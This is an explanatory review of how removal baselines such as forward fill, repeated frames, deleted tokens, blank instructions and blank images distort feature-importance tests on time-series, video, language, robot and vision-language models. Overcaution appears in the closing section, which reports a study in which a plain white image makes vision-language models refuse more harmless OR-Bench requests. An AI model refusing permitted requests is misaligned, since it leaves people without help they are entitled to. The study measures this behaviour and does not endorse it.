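Suppose a spike at step 5 changes the prediction at step 7. Replacing steps 5 to 7 removes the spike and has a large effect, while replacing only steps 6 and 7 has almost none. Step 5's score is the difference between these two effects, so it is high. Step 4 gets a score near zero because replacing steps 4 to 7 has about the same effect as replacing steps 5 to 7. The method subtracts effects instead of replacing step 5 alone because the later measurements could still reveal step 5's value.

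WinIT averages these scores over the predictions in a window, which was 10 steps long in the main experiments. It scored 0.996 on the delayed spikes. When Leung and colleagues varied the window, performance improved up to a length of three steps and then levelled off. Three steps is just long enough to include the two-step delay, so a shorter window would miss the cause.

The generator in WinIT uses only data from before the gap, so a generated heart rate may be inconsistent with the blood pressure recorded during the same hours, which the model still receives. In the position example, a generator that had learned steady motion would predict a last position close to 3, so the last frame would get almost no credit.

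### How long to carry a value forward

Leung and colleagues also found that the length of the forward fill can affect which explanation methods look best. Tonekaboni and colleagues carried the earlier value through to the end of the record, which removes far more data when the important observation comes early. Leung and colleagues compared this with stopping the fill once the real value had moved more than one standard deviation from the first value replaced. A third version used the same stopping rule but fixed the total number of observations replaced.

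On the task of predicting deaths in intensive care, WinIT caused the largest loss of accuracy under all three rules. How gradient methods compared with the other removal methods depended on the rule. Integrated gradients tended to pick recent observations, so filling to the end of the record replaced fewer values for it than for the other methods. Researchers who carry values forward therefore need to state how far they carried them.

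### One frame repeated

Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, used a repeated frame to study how much video models depend on motion. They tested C3D, a convolutional network that classifies actions in 16-frame clips. Replacing each clip with copies of one of its frames lowered accuracy from 79 to 54 per cent on UCF101, a collection of videos of 101 actions, and from 47 to 31 per cent on the larger Kinetics collection.

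Missing motion was only one possible reason. Frozen clips were also unlike the moving clips C3D had learned from, and the repeated frame might have been a poor view of the action. Huang and colleagues tried to remove both problems without retraining C3D. They trained a generator, without action labels, to turn a single frame into a 16-frame clip that would produce nearly the same internal activations in C3D as the real video. They also tried different frames from each video and kept the one whose generated clip gave C3D's most confident prediction.

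With both changes, the loss of accuracy shrank from 25 points to 6 on UCF101 and from 15 points to 5 on Kinetics. On UCF101 most of the recovery came from the generator, which suggests that the frozen input had caused much of the original loss. Choosing a better frame helped more on Kinetics. C3D was about as accurate as on the real clips for about 40 per cent of UCF101 actions and 35 per cent of Kinetics actions. Push-ups and juggling were among the actions that still needed the real motion.

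Huang and colleagues describe the remaining losses as upper bounds on the effect of motion. That is reasonable for motion that a still frame can't reveal. But the generator could produce the movement of a typical push-up from a person's pose, so C3D may depend on motion more than these figures suggest. Choosing the most confident frame may also have removed distracting frames, which would offset some of the loss from missing motion.

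### Comparing ways to fill a gap in a video

In October 2026, Wijayasingha used forward fill to search for sufficient frame subsets, small sets of frames that preserve a model's prediction when copies of them replace all the others. A set S qualifies if

[p(full video) − p(S)] / p(full video) ≤ 0.1,

where p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. The search removes frames one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves p highest. It then restores them in reverse order until the set qualifies.

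On UCF101, a network called MC3-18 classified 84 per cent of videos correctly from an average of 1.1 frames, compared with 85 per cent from all 16. Most of these inputs were therefore still pictures. The small drop is compatible with the large loss that Huang and colleagues found, because the search selects frames that preserve the prediction and so was bound to keep accuracy close to its original level. The result shows that most of the videos contain a frame that is enough for MC3-18, but freezing an arbitrary frame could still reduce accuracy.

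Wijayasingha also compared five fills by how much they changed the predicted probabilities. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 10,000, where zero means the probabilities did not change. Wijayasingha tested MC3-18 on UCF101 and V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something v2, whose labels depend more on movement.

| Fill | UCF101 | Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
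| Later frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Interpolated pixels | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |
| Mean of the available frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |

Repeating a real frame changed the predictions least on both datasets. But as with blurring, the change may be small partly because the repeated frame still shows much of what was in the frame it replaced.

The interpolation result suggests that leakage is not the whole explanation. Interpolated frames use information from both sides of the gap, yet they changed the predictions more than repeated frames did. Blending pixels can produce double images when something moves, and the models may have reacted to those.

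Wijayasingha (2026), in *MoCKEFA*, states that a neutral fill must not leak information about the removed feature or greatly change the input distribution. The method divides a video into groups of adjacent frames, represents each group by one repeated keyframe and calculates Shapley values for the groups. Wijayasingha rejects interpolation because a good interpolation program could work out where a ball and a hand had been in the missing frame. A model may be able to infer this too, but then its prediction will stay the same without the frame, and the frame will correctly get a low score.

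To compare fills, Wijayasingha removed one random group from each video and measured the change in the model's internal representation. The fills included earlier frames, later frames, half of each, and an average of the outputs from both. All the fills that repeated real frames gave almost the same result. Zeros caused about twice as much change on UCF101 and about a third more on Something-Something v2, as measured by KL divergence. The two October studies come from the same researcher and share datasets, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

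*MoCKEFA* also provides evidence that freezing frames changes predictions more often when movement matters. The model's predicted class stayed the same for 98 per cent of UCF101 videos, with an average of 3.7 keyframes per video, but for only 89 per cent of Something-Something v2 videos, even with an average of 5.9. In some settings the repeated keyframes raised the model's average confidence, and the explanations tended to be worse in those settings.

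### Conflicting results on repeated frames

In *Temporal Preservation over Processing*, Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues (June 2026) tested two detectors that locate objects or body joints in the last frame of a clip. The 2D detector treated the frames as extra colour channels of a single image, and the 3D detector used convolutions across time. The researchers hid frames by replacing them with the dataset's mean colour, and also shuffled or duplicated frames. The surgical clips had 12 frames and the cow clips had 20. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

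| Change to the clip | Surgery, 2D | Surgery, 3D | Cow pose, 2D | Cow pose, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Last frame hidden | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| Only last frame kept | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
| All frames shuffled | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.483 | 0.560 |
| All but last shuffled | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.669 |
| Every third frame duplicated | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.954 | 0.950 |

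Duplicating frames lowered the scores by at most 0.027, whereas repeating one frame lowered C3D's accuracy on UCF101 by 25 percentage points. The second test was more severe because C3D had to name an action from a clip with no movement. The duplicated clips still contained several distinct frames, and the detectors only had to describe the last one. Neither result shows how forward fill over, say, half of a clip would affect another model.

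Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the 2D detector relies on the last frame, because its performance collapsed in both tasks when that frame was hidden. The surgical results fit this conclusion well, but in the cow task the same type of detector scored zero when only the last frame was left. It may need the earlier frames too, or the 19 frames of plain colour may have disrupted it. Repeating the last frame 20 times would help distinguish these explanations, because the detector would receive the same view of the cow without the blank frames.

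Freezing a video can also change how some language models write their descriptions of it. In *VIDEOSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often such models repeat a phrase of five tokens (words or parts of words) within a description. For ShareGPT4Video, the rate was 85 per cent with 16 genuine frames but 12 per cent with a static video. For Qwen3-VL, the rates were 12 and 11 per cent. A tester who compares the wording of descriptions may therefore mistake a change in style for a change in what the model recognised.

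Cao and colleagues also found that a video made of real frames can still be unnatural. When they replaced 2 of 32 frames with frames from a different video, the repetition rate of one LLaVA-Video model rose from 8 to 17 per cent. Blurring or masking the same two frames changed the rate by no more than 2 percentage points.

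## Deleted words and empty instructions

Deleting a word without filling the gap can still add evidence. For example, deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Other ways of hiding a word avoid this problem but change something else.

### Ways to remove a word

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and also encodes the token's position. Suppose a tester wants to remove "red cup" from "Put the red cup on the shelf".

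| Method | What the model receives | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Put the on the shelf" | The text is shorter, later words move forward and the grammar breaks |
| Blocked attention | The full text, but no other word can draw on "red cup" | Length and positions stay the same, and the other words get more weight |
| Mask token | A reserved symbol for each hidden token | Length and positions stay the same, but the symbol may mean nothing to the model |
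| Padding token | The symbol that fills out short texts in a batch | Length and positions stay the same, but models normally never attend to this symbol |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros for each hidden token | Length and positions stay the same, but the zeros match no word |
| Neutral phrase | "Put the object on the shelf" | The grammar survives, but the phrase has a meaning of its own |
| Empty string | No instruction | All the user's words disappear, but the surrounding chat format stays |

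Blocking works on attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens in a transformer. Each token gets a score s, and its share of the attention is

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

Setting token j's attention score sⱼ to minus infinity makes its weight zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If three tokens each have a score of 0, they each get a third of the attention, and blocking one gives the other two half each. In a simplified layer without biases or position information, a token with a zero embedding also gets a score of 0. It contributes nothing but keeps its third of the attention, so the other two tokens still get a third each instead of half.

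The block has to apply in every layer and to all other tokens, or a neighbouring word can pick up the hidden information early on and pass it along. The AtMan method changes the scores s instead of editing the text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it with Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AtMan scored 0.315 for ranking the answer words above the rest, compared with 0.113 for random scores and 0.565 for a gradient method. This result measures how well AtMan finds answers in a passage, and is weaker evidence about whether its altered attention is a realistic form of removal.

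Testers also have to decide how much to remove at once. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that it is common to mask words with a special token or embedding. They mask whole words because models split words differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B treats it as one, so deleting a single token would remove only part of the word in Llama but all of it in Qwen. Even a whole word can be too small a unit. In their example "He is a green hand", "green hand" means "beginner". Hiding either word destroys the idiom, so testing the two words separately would count its effect twice.

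### Accuracy as a measure of unusual text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made an early systematic comparison in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and judging how two sentences relate logically (SNLI). They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens in five ways: deletion, blocked attention, mask tokens, zero embeddings, and averaging over plausible words from a language model. Every method removed the same tokens, so they took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of more unusual inputs.

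Blocked attention and mask tokens did best. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention.

Filling the gaps with plausible words regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. This is surprising, since such words are supposed to keep the input ordinary. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how ordinary the input is. If the generator puts "wonderful" into a gap in a negative review, the sentence may read normally but have the wrong sentiment. The low accuracy may therefore come from misleading words rather than strange text.

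The good result for mask tokens may not carry over to newer models either. BERT and RoBERTa learned by predicting masked words, so they had seen many masks. Most chat models learned by predicting the next token and have no mask token.

Hase and colleagues also explain why an unfamiliar substitute is a problem even when the calculation is correct. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words and tests it by replacing the word with a mask. Every importance score then depends on the model's output when the input is just the mask. No training example showed what that output should be, so it depends largely on the initial weights and other settings. Two copies trained on the same words could therefore give the same word different scores, even though people expect the scores to reflect what the model learned.

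Their remedy was to add, for each training example, a copy that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens, with the same correct label. Accuracy on partial inputs rose by up to 22.9 points for BERT on SNLI, and the differences between methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

The training also changed which explanations looked good. On SNLI, a random search could find small sets of words that preserved the ordinary models' confidence, raising it by 1.54 points on average. For the retrained models, the best sets from the same kind of search lowered confidence by 15.38 points. Some of the sets had probably seemed sufficient because the ordinary models responded erratically to fragments.

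### A guess that matches the answer

Deletion can also make an essential part of a prompt look unimportant. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether language models can predict how changes to a prompt will affect their answers. In one example, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours Kalinda and her mother will need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many. The prompt also included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests.

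Together the two place 6 pieces a minute, so they need 60 minutes, or 1 hour. The model answered 1 in all five samples, despite the request for a smaller number. Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time and sampled five new answers.

| Part removed | Answers | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working rates | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 in 5 |
| Conversion to hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5 in 5 |
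| Request for a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 in 5 |

By this measure, the conversion to hours matters five times as much as the numbers in the problem, but nobody can calculate the answer without those numbers. When they were missing, the model guessed a small, generic number of hours, and its usual guess happened to be correct.

If the original answer never varies, the share of answers that change is

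share changed = 1 − g,

where g is the probability that the model's guess equals the original answer. Here g was 4/5. If the puzzle had been larger and the correct answer had been 7 hours, the same five guesses would all have counted as changes. The measured importance of the numbers would have risen from 1 in 5 to 5 in 5, although the model used them in the same way.

Replacing the numbers would avoid the coincidence. With 720 pieces, a model that does the arithmetic should answer 2. Replacement tests whether the answer changes with the numbers, whereas deletion tests whether the model can reach the same answer without them.

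Removing one part at a time can also miss an effect that depends on the rest of the prompt. Removing the request for a smaller number changed nothing, but one of the five answers without the conversion was 30, half the correct number of minutes, so the model sometimes followed the request when the rest of the prompt was different. Five samples of one puzzle are too few to estimate these rates well, but they show how the error arises.

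### Empty strings and "N/A"

When a tester replaces a user's whole message with an empty string, the model still receives the markers that chat software usually puts around the user's turn, and often a developer's instructions before it. The model may respond to the empty turn with a greeting, a request for clarification or a guess at what the user wanted, or it may decline to answer. Comparing its normal answer with a greeting shows that the message mattered, but not which information in it mattered. If the tester deletes the markers too, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

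Some testers prefer a phrase meant to have no content, such as "N/A". *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) used such inputs to estimate which answers a language model was biased towards when the input had no real content. The paper averaged the model's responses to "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string, and found that the choice of content-free input affected the results.

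The choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model gives a film review a 60 per cent probability of being positive. If it gives "N/A" 70 per cent and an empty string 50 per cent, the review lowers the probability by 10 points compared with "N/A" but raises it by 10 points compared with the empty string. "N/A" also has ordinary uses, such as marking questions on a form that do not apply, and a model may have learned to associate it with particular answers.

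*EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) compared replacement instructions in a model that steers a robotic endoscope. The researchers kept the images and the model's random noise fixed, changed the text, and measured how far the predicted movements shifted. In one task, an empty string shifted them by 44.4 units, a jumbled instruction by 29.4, and an unfamiliar but sensible instruction by 61.2. Across the tasks, the empty string caused shifts of 19.2 to 50.9 units.

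Naming an irrelevant object can have a much weaker effect than an empty string. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions of two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 recorded moments from simulated tasks. They measured the effects inside the networks by how much each layer contributed to errors in the predicted movements. Both models responded strongly to an empty string and to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", but much less to an instruction naming an object that was not in the scene. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right object. These measurements can't show whether the robots would have completed their tasks.

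An empty prompt is more suitable when the model has learned to handle it. Some developers randomly drop prompts during training so that the model also learns to produce an output without one. The empty prompt then works like a learned missing-value marker.

### Robots with blank instructions

Robot experiments are a good way to test empty instructions because success is easy to score. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and returns movements. Many studies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. The Spatial, Object and Goal groups vary the location, the object and the aim respectively, and the Long group has longer tasks. All the Goal tasks take place in the same scene, but in the other groups the arrangement of objects often reveals which task the robot was trained on in that scene.

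Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, gave several models a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks as it had with normal instructions, and the researchers concluded that in practice it behaved like a model without language. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, and Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, repeated the test. The table below shows the percentage of tasks that models completed without an instruction. With normal instructions, the same models completed between 85 and 99 per cent of the tasks in each group.

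| Model | Study | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fang and colleagues | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Grant and colleagues | 58.0 | 96.0 | 12.0 | – |
| π0 | Fang and colleagues | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | Fang and colleagues | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0.5 | Grant and colleagues | 62.0 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 56.6 |
| X-VLA | Grant and colleagues | 48.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 |

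The Goal results show that OpenVLA-OFT uses language when the scene doesn't determine the task. Fei and colleagues had reported a significant loss for this model only on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the later figures. The two later studies also report different figures for π0.5 on the Object tasks, 56.6 and 22.0 per cent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the lower figure comes from 50 trials and has a margin of error of about 11 points. Differences in the trained models or in how the software handles a blank instruction could explain it.

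A robot that picked one of the ten Goal tasks at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed 10 per cent of the time. Most of the Goal scores are close to that, so the low scores don't mean that the blank instruction disabled the robots. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports 8.8 per cent for another model. π0 is an exception. It did badly in every group, so the blank instruction may have disrupted its movements as well as its choice of task.

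Tests on physical robots can use the same design. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a robot arm has to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf or put a drink in one of nine cells. The starting scene is the same for every target, so only the instruction identifies the right one. A robot that can press any button but picks one at random would be right a quarter of the time, which gives testers a baseline.

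### A different instruction in the same scene

A robot that succeeds without an instruction may ignore language, may use language but be able to infer the task from the scene, or may have practised a default behaviour that the blank triggers. For example, if a table holds a tin of soup and a bottle of sauce, and the robot always picked up the soup from this arrangement in training, these three explanations predict different responses to other text.

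| Explanation | Blank | "Pick up the sauce" | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores language | Soup | Soup | Soup |
| Infers the task if the text does not specify one | Soup | Sauce | Soup |
| Has a default for blanks | Soup | Sauce | Unpredictable |

An empty instruction can't distinguish between the three explanations. A different valid instruction shows whether the robot ignores language, and an unrelated sentence can help distinguish between the other two.

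Jiang, Cao and colleagues ran both kinds of test in *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026). For the first, they used scenes with six objects and asked each robot for an object other than the one it had practised with in that scene. The table shows how often the robot approached or tried to handle each object.

| Setting | Model | Requested object (%) | Original object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
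| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The requested objects were visible and within reach, and in the simulation all of them had appeared during training. The result is therefore strong evidence that the scene, not the instruction, usually determined the target.

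But the text did affect the models' performance. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, success on the original Object tasks fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent for π0.5 and from 98.5 to 52.8 per cent for GR00T. Replacing only the nouns with random ones left success at 96.6 and 94.4 per cent, so the object names had little influence here. A tester who used only a blank or an unrelated sentence might have attributed the whole drop in success to the missing object name.

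The researchers also trained simple classifiers, which read the requested object from the models' internal activations with high accuracy. So the models represented the request but rarely acted on it. No row of the table of explanations matches this combination exactly. The scene determined the target, while the text affected how well the robot carried out the task.

A blank instruction does not seem to have had a special meaning for π0.5. With an unrelated sentence, the model succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time on Spatial, 64.9 on Object, 11.7 on Goal and 78.6 on Long. These figures are fairly close to those Fang and colleagues got with no instruction, although the Object result from Grant and colleagues is much lower. If the blank triggered its own default behaviour, we would have no reason to expect such similar figures.

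Fang and colleagues built a larger set of 50 changed tasks called LIBERO-CF, which includes new targets, longer tasks and unfamiliar objects. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether it touched the object from the original task. The gripper could touch both objects in one trial.

| Model | Average success with no instruction (%) | Touched requested object (%) | Touched original object (%) |
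|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1 | 4.7 | 83.6 |
| π0.5 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 |
| π0 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 63.0 |

A large drop on the blank test is not good evidence that a model follows instructions. π0 would have ranked as by far the most dependent on language by that test, but it touched the requested object only about as often as π0.5 did.

The models also had some success that the figures don't show. On the changed Spatial tasks, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9 per cent of trials and the original one in 37.1 per cent. With a blank instruction on tasks of this kind, π0.5 mostly reached for the original object. A new instruction spread its grasps between the original and the requested object, so the words had some influence on where it reached.

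A robot may also fail a changed task because it lacks the skill. To check this, the researchers removed the original object from the scene and kept the new instruction. On average across the three models, the robot then touched the requested object in 64.4 per cent of trials, up from 39.0 per cent, and its success rate doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. The original object had therefore caused many of the failures. The remaining failures could be due to missing skills or difficulty with the instruction.

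Training examples seem to explain much of the preference for the original object. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and zero to two demonstrations of the alternatives, then tested it on a physical robot. Success at putting a cup in a basket rose from 0 out of 10 with no demonstrations to 2 with one and 8 with two. Success at picking up the cup on the right rose from 0 to 3 and then fell to 2, so adding an example did not always help.

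### Training with dropped instructions

A developer might hope to make blank instructions a fair test by including them in training. Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5 as part of a method for making robots follow instructions more closely. The method calculates one movement with the instruction and another without it, and exaggerates the difference:

movement = a_blank + ω × (a_instruction − a_blank).

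With ω = 1 this gives the usual movement, and they used 1.5. The expression in brackets is the effect of the instruction relative to a blank, so how well the blank works as a substitute directly affects what the robot does.

Without any extra training, the method raised the share of changed Spatial tasks in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 39.3 to 52.0 per cent. With a version of π0.5 trained with randomly dropped instructions, the share fell to 9.5 per cent, and the robot touched the original object in 89.3 per cent of trials. The same formula had helped the ordinary model, so the extra training probably caused the decline. Most of the training scenes were enough to identify the task without the words, and training with blank instructions probably made the model rely on the scene even more.

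Random dropping can therefore make the blank familiar but still weaken the behaviour the tester wants to measure. A separate model trained to act from images alone was a better source of a_blank. Across all the changed tasks, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3 per cent of trials when a_blank came from this separate model, compared with 40.5 per cent when it came from giving the ordinary model a blank.

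## Blank images, refusals and default answers

A vision-language model takes an image and text and returns text. To find out whether it uses the image, testers often replace the image with a null input, one meant to carry no content, such as a plain black or grey rectangle. The model may then give a different kind of reply, not just a different answer.

Suppose a model is given an X-ray and answers "yes" to the question "Is there a fracture?" Given a black rectangle instead, it might reply that it can't see an X-ray, return nothing, answer "no" by default, or describe a fracture that isn't in the image. A simple comparison of outputs counts the refusal, the empty reply and the default "no" as changes, although none of them shows what in the X-ray led to the original "yes".

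A refusal effect is a change in output that arises because the substitute makes the model decline or give an unusable answer, not because its decision changed. Let u be the share of blank-image replies that are unusable, and k the share of the usable ones that contain a different decision. If every original reply was usable, then

share of outputs changed = u + (1 − u) × k.

If the model refuses 40 per cent of the time and no usable decision changes, the measured effect is still 40 per cent.

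### Eight versions of a driving scene

*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the refusal effect in a driving test. The researchers showed vision-language models a simulated road from above and asked for one of five actions: STOP, SLOW, STRAIGHT, LEFT or RIGHT. The main comparison used 144 frames from four scenarios (light traffic, dense traffic, a merge and a blocked lane). Each model received every frame in eight conditions, always with the same prompt.

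| Condition | What the model receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The true frame | Reference for the other conditions |
| Repeat | The true frame again | How often the action changes by itself |
| Blank | Uniform mid-grey | Whether the model reads the image at all |
| Noise | Random coloured pixels | Whether it uses any content |
| Shuffled | Another frame from the same scenario | Whether it uses this particular frame |
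| Other scenario | A frame from a different scenario | Whether it uses the context of the scene |
| Text only | No image | Whether the prompt alone is enough |
| Mirrored | The frame flipped across the lanes | Whether it swaps LEFT and RIGHT |

The simplest measure, IDI, is the share of frames on which the blank image changes the action. It can miss a real dependence. De Curtò and colleagues built an artificial driver that reacted to the pixels, and its IDI was only 0.083 because most of the frames were symmetric. Their main measure is therefore Cramér's V, which compares how often each action occurs in each condition:

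V = √[ χ² / (n × (m − 1)) ], where χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

The expected counts are those that would occur if the condition made no difference. n is the number of replies, and m is the smaller of the number of conditions and the number of actions. V is 0 when the mix of actions is the same in every condition. With two conditions, it is 1 when they have no action in common. For the artificial driver, V was 0.61.

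V can also miss changes in individual actions. If LEFT and RIGHT were equally common and a blank image turned each into the other, every action would change but the proportions would stay the same. V would be 0 and IDI would be 1, so it is worth calculating both.

### An effect made of unusable replies

For one model, V was 0.46 when de Curtò and colleagues compared all outputs, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. When they compared only the replies that contained an action, V was 0. The software had failed to find an action in 54 of the 144 replies to blank images and in 1 of the 144 replies to real ones. These counts are enough to explain the V of 0.46, because sorting the replies only into usable and unusable gives a V of about 0.47, or 0.46 with a common correction for small tables.

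The V of 0 covers only the 90 blank-image replies that contained an action. Nobody knows what the model would have chosen in the other 54, so the result doesn't prove that the model's decisions are independent of the image.

A reply may be unusable because the model reached the length limit while writing out its reasoning, rather than because it refused to answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, two Kimi models lost 64 and 60 per cent of their replies this way. A limit of 4,096 tokens and a fixed answer format reduced the losses to 28 and 0.7 per cent. De Curtò and colleagues recorded every such reply as a failure. In live driving, the software slowed the car after an unusable reply, but they did not count this as the model's decision because it came from the software's safety rule.

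### Default actions

A model can also respond to a missing scene with a valid action, which a check for unusable replies won't catch. Qwen2.5-VL-72B output STOP for every blank image, every noise image and every prompt without an image, 432 times in all. The table shows how often four models repeated the action they had given for the real frame.

| Model | Same frame again (%) | Blank (%) | Noise (%) | No image (%) | Other scenario (%) |
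|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.9 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 33.3 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 87.5 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 22.2 | 47.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 18.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |

Qwen chose STOP for 57 of the 144 real frames, so its answers to real frames matched its answer to the blank image 39.6 per cent of the time. Such matches hide the effect of the missing image, as the lucky guesses did in the puzzle example. A test set with more blocked lanes would probably have made the same model look less dependent on the image. The default can also vary with the null image. Cosmos3 answered SLOW to grey and STOP to noise. It chose SLOW for 32 real frames and STOP for only 13, so its IDI was 0.78 with grey and 0.91 with noise.

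MiniCPM had the largest possible IDI, 1.000, because it answered STOP to every null input and never to a real frame. But it answered SLOW to 142 of the 144 real frames, and replacing a frame with one from a different scenario almost never changed its action, so it hardly distinguished one road from another. A tester who used only blank images would have ranked it as the most image-dependent of the models.

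Qwen did respond to the scene. It chose STOP when the vehicle ahead was typically 5.0 metres away, SLOW at 26.8 metres and LEFT at 33.2 metres. But it never answered RIGHT in any condition, even when the frames were mirrored. De Curtò and colleagues infer that its LEFT means the road is clear. The blank-image test could not have shown either that Qwen's answers varied with distance or that they didn't vary with direction.

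For a smaller model, SmolVLM, the result depended on whether the tester blanked the image or removed it. SmolVLM kept its action on 90 per cent of frames when the image was grey, but on only 10 per cent when there was no image. The first test suggests that the model ignores the picture, and the second that it depends on it heavily. A grey image still adds image tokens, the units that represent a picture inside the model, and the presence of these tokens mattered much more than what they represented.

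The prompt also affects the measure. When de Curtò and colleagues added worked examples to Qwen's prompt, the model gave the same action for 96 per cent of frames, up from 37 per cent. Yet its IDI, which is meant to measure dependence on the image, rose from 0.63 to 1.00.

A default answer can distort a score for the whole task in the same way. In a separate, exploratory test, Gemma 4 chose the general direction of a simulated rover, and a conventional program did the steering. The rover reached its goal in 8 of 25 trials with real images and in none with blank ones. It also reached its goal in 14 trials with random directions and in 24 when the direction was always LEFT. The drop with blank images occurred because Gemma answered STOP at every step, so it doesn't show that the model's vision helped the rover.

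### The repeated image

Kimi-K3 looked dependent on the image by every ordinary measure. The blank changed its action on 77.1 per cent of frames, V was 0.302, and this V was also very unlikely to be chance. But when it received the identical frame a second time, its action changed on 79.2 per cent of frames, even with the setting for random variation at zero. This second figure is the noise floor, and de Curtò and colleagues subtract it:

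adjusted IDI = 0.771 − 0.792 = −0.021.

The same test, run 30 minutes earlier, had given an adjusted value of 0.160. De Curtò and colleagues classify the model's actions as random with respect to the image. They add that the result may depend on the settings they used to get usable replies, and they do not claim that the model is always random.

The subtraction shows that a single action from Kimi-K3 reveals little about the frame, but the blank could still have had an effect. Suppose a model answers STOP to 60 per cent of real images and SLOW to the rest, at random, and always answers STOP to a blank. Two replies to the same real image differ 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while a reply to a real image and one to a blank differ 40 per cent of the time. The adjusted value is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08, even though the blank changed the model's behaviour. Kimi-K3's V suggests that its mix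 of actions also differed between conditions.

### A blank image beside a text request

A blank image can change how often a model refuses, even when the request has nothing to do with images. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent text requests to 17 open models with and without a plain white image. They tested five of the models with reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings. They used 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky, such as a question about inventing an online persona for a harmless prank, and 655 harmful ones, all from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

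A rise in refusals may mean that a model refuses more readily in general, or that it has become worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty. Let F be the share of harmless requests that the model refuses and H the share of harmful ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.16) is about −1, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

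separation = z(H) − z(F)

refusal threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A lower threshold means more refusals. For example, a model that refuses 16 per cent of harmless requests and 84 per cent of harmful ones has a separation of 2 and a threshold of 0. If a blank image raises these rates to 50 and 98 per cent, the separation is still about 2 but the threshold falls to about −1. Zhang and colleagues report this fall as a shift of +1, so a positive shift means more refusals.

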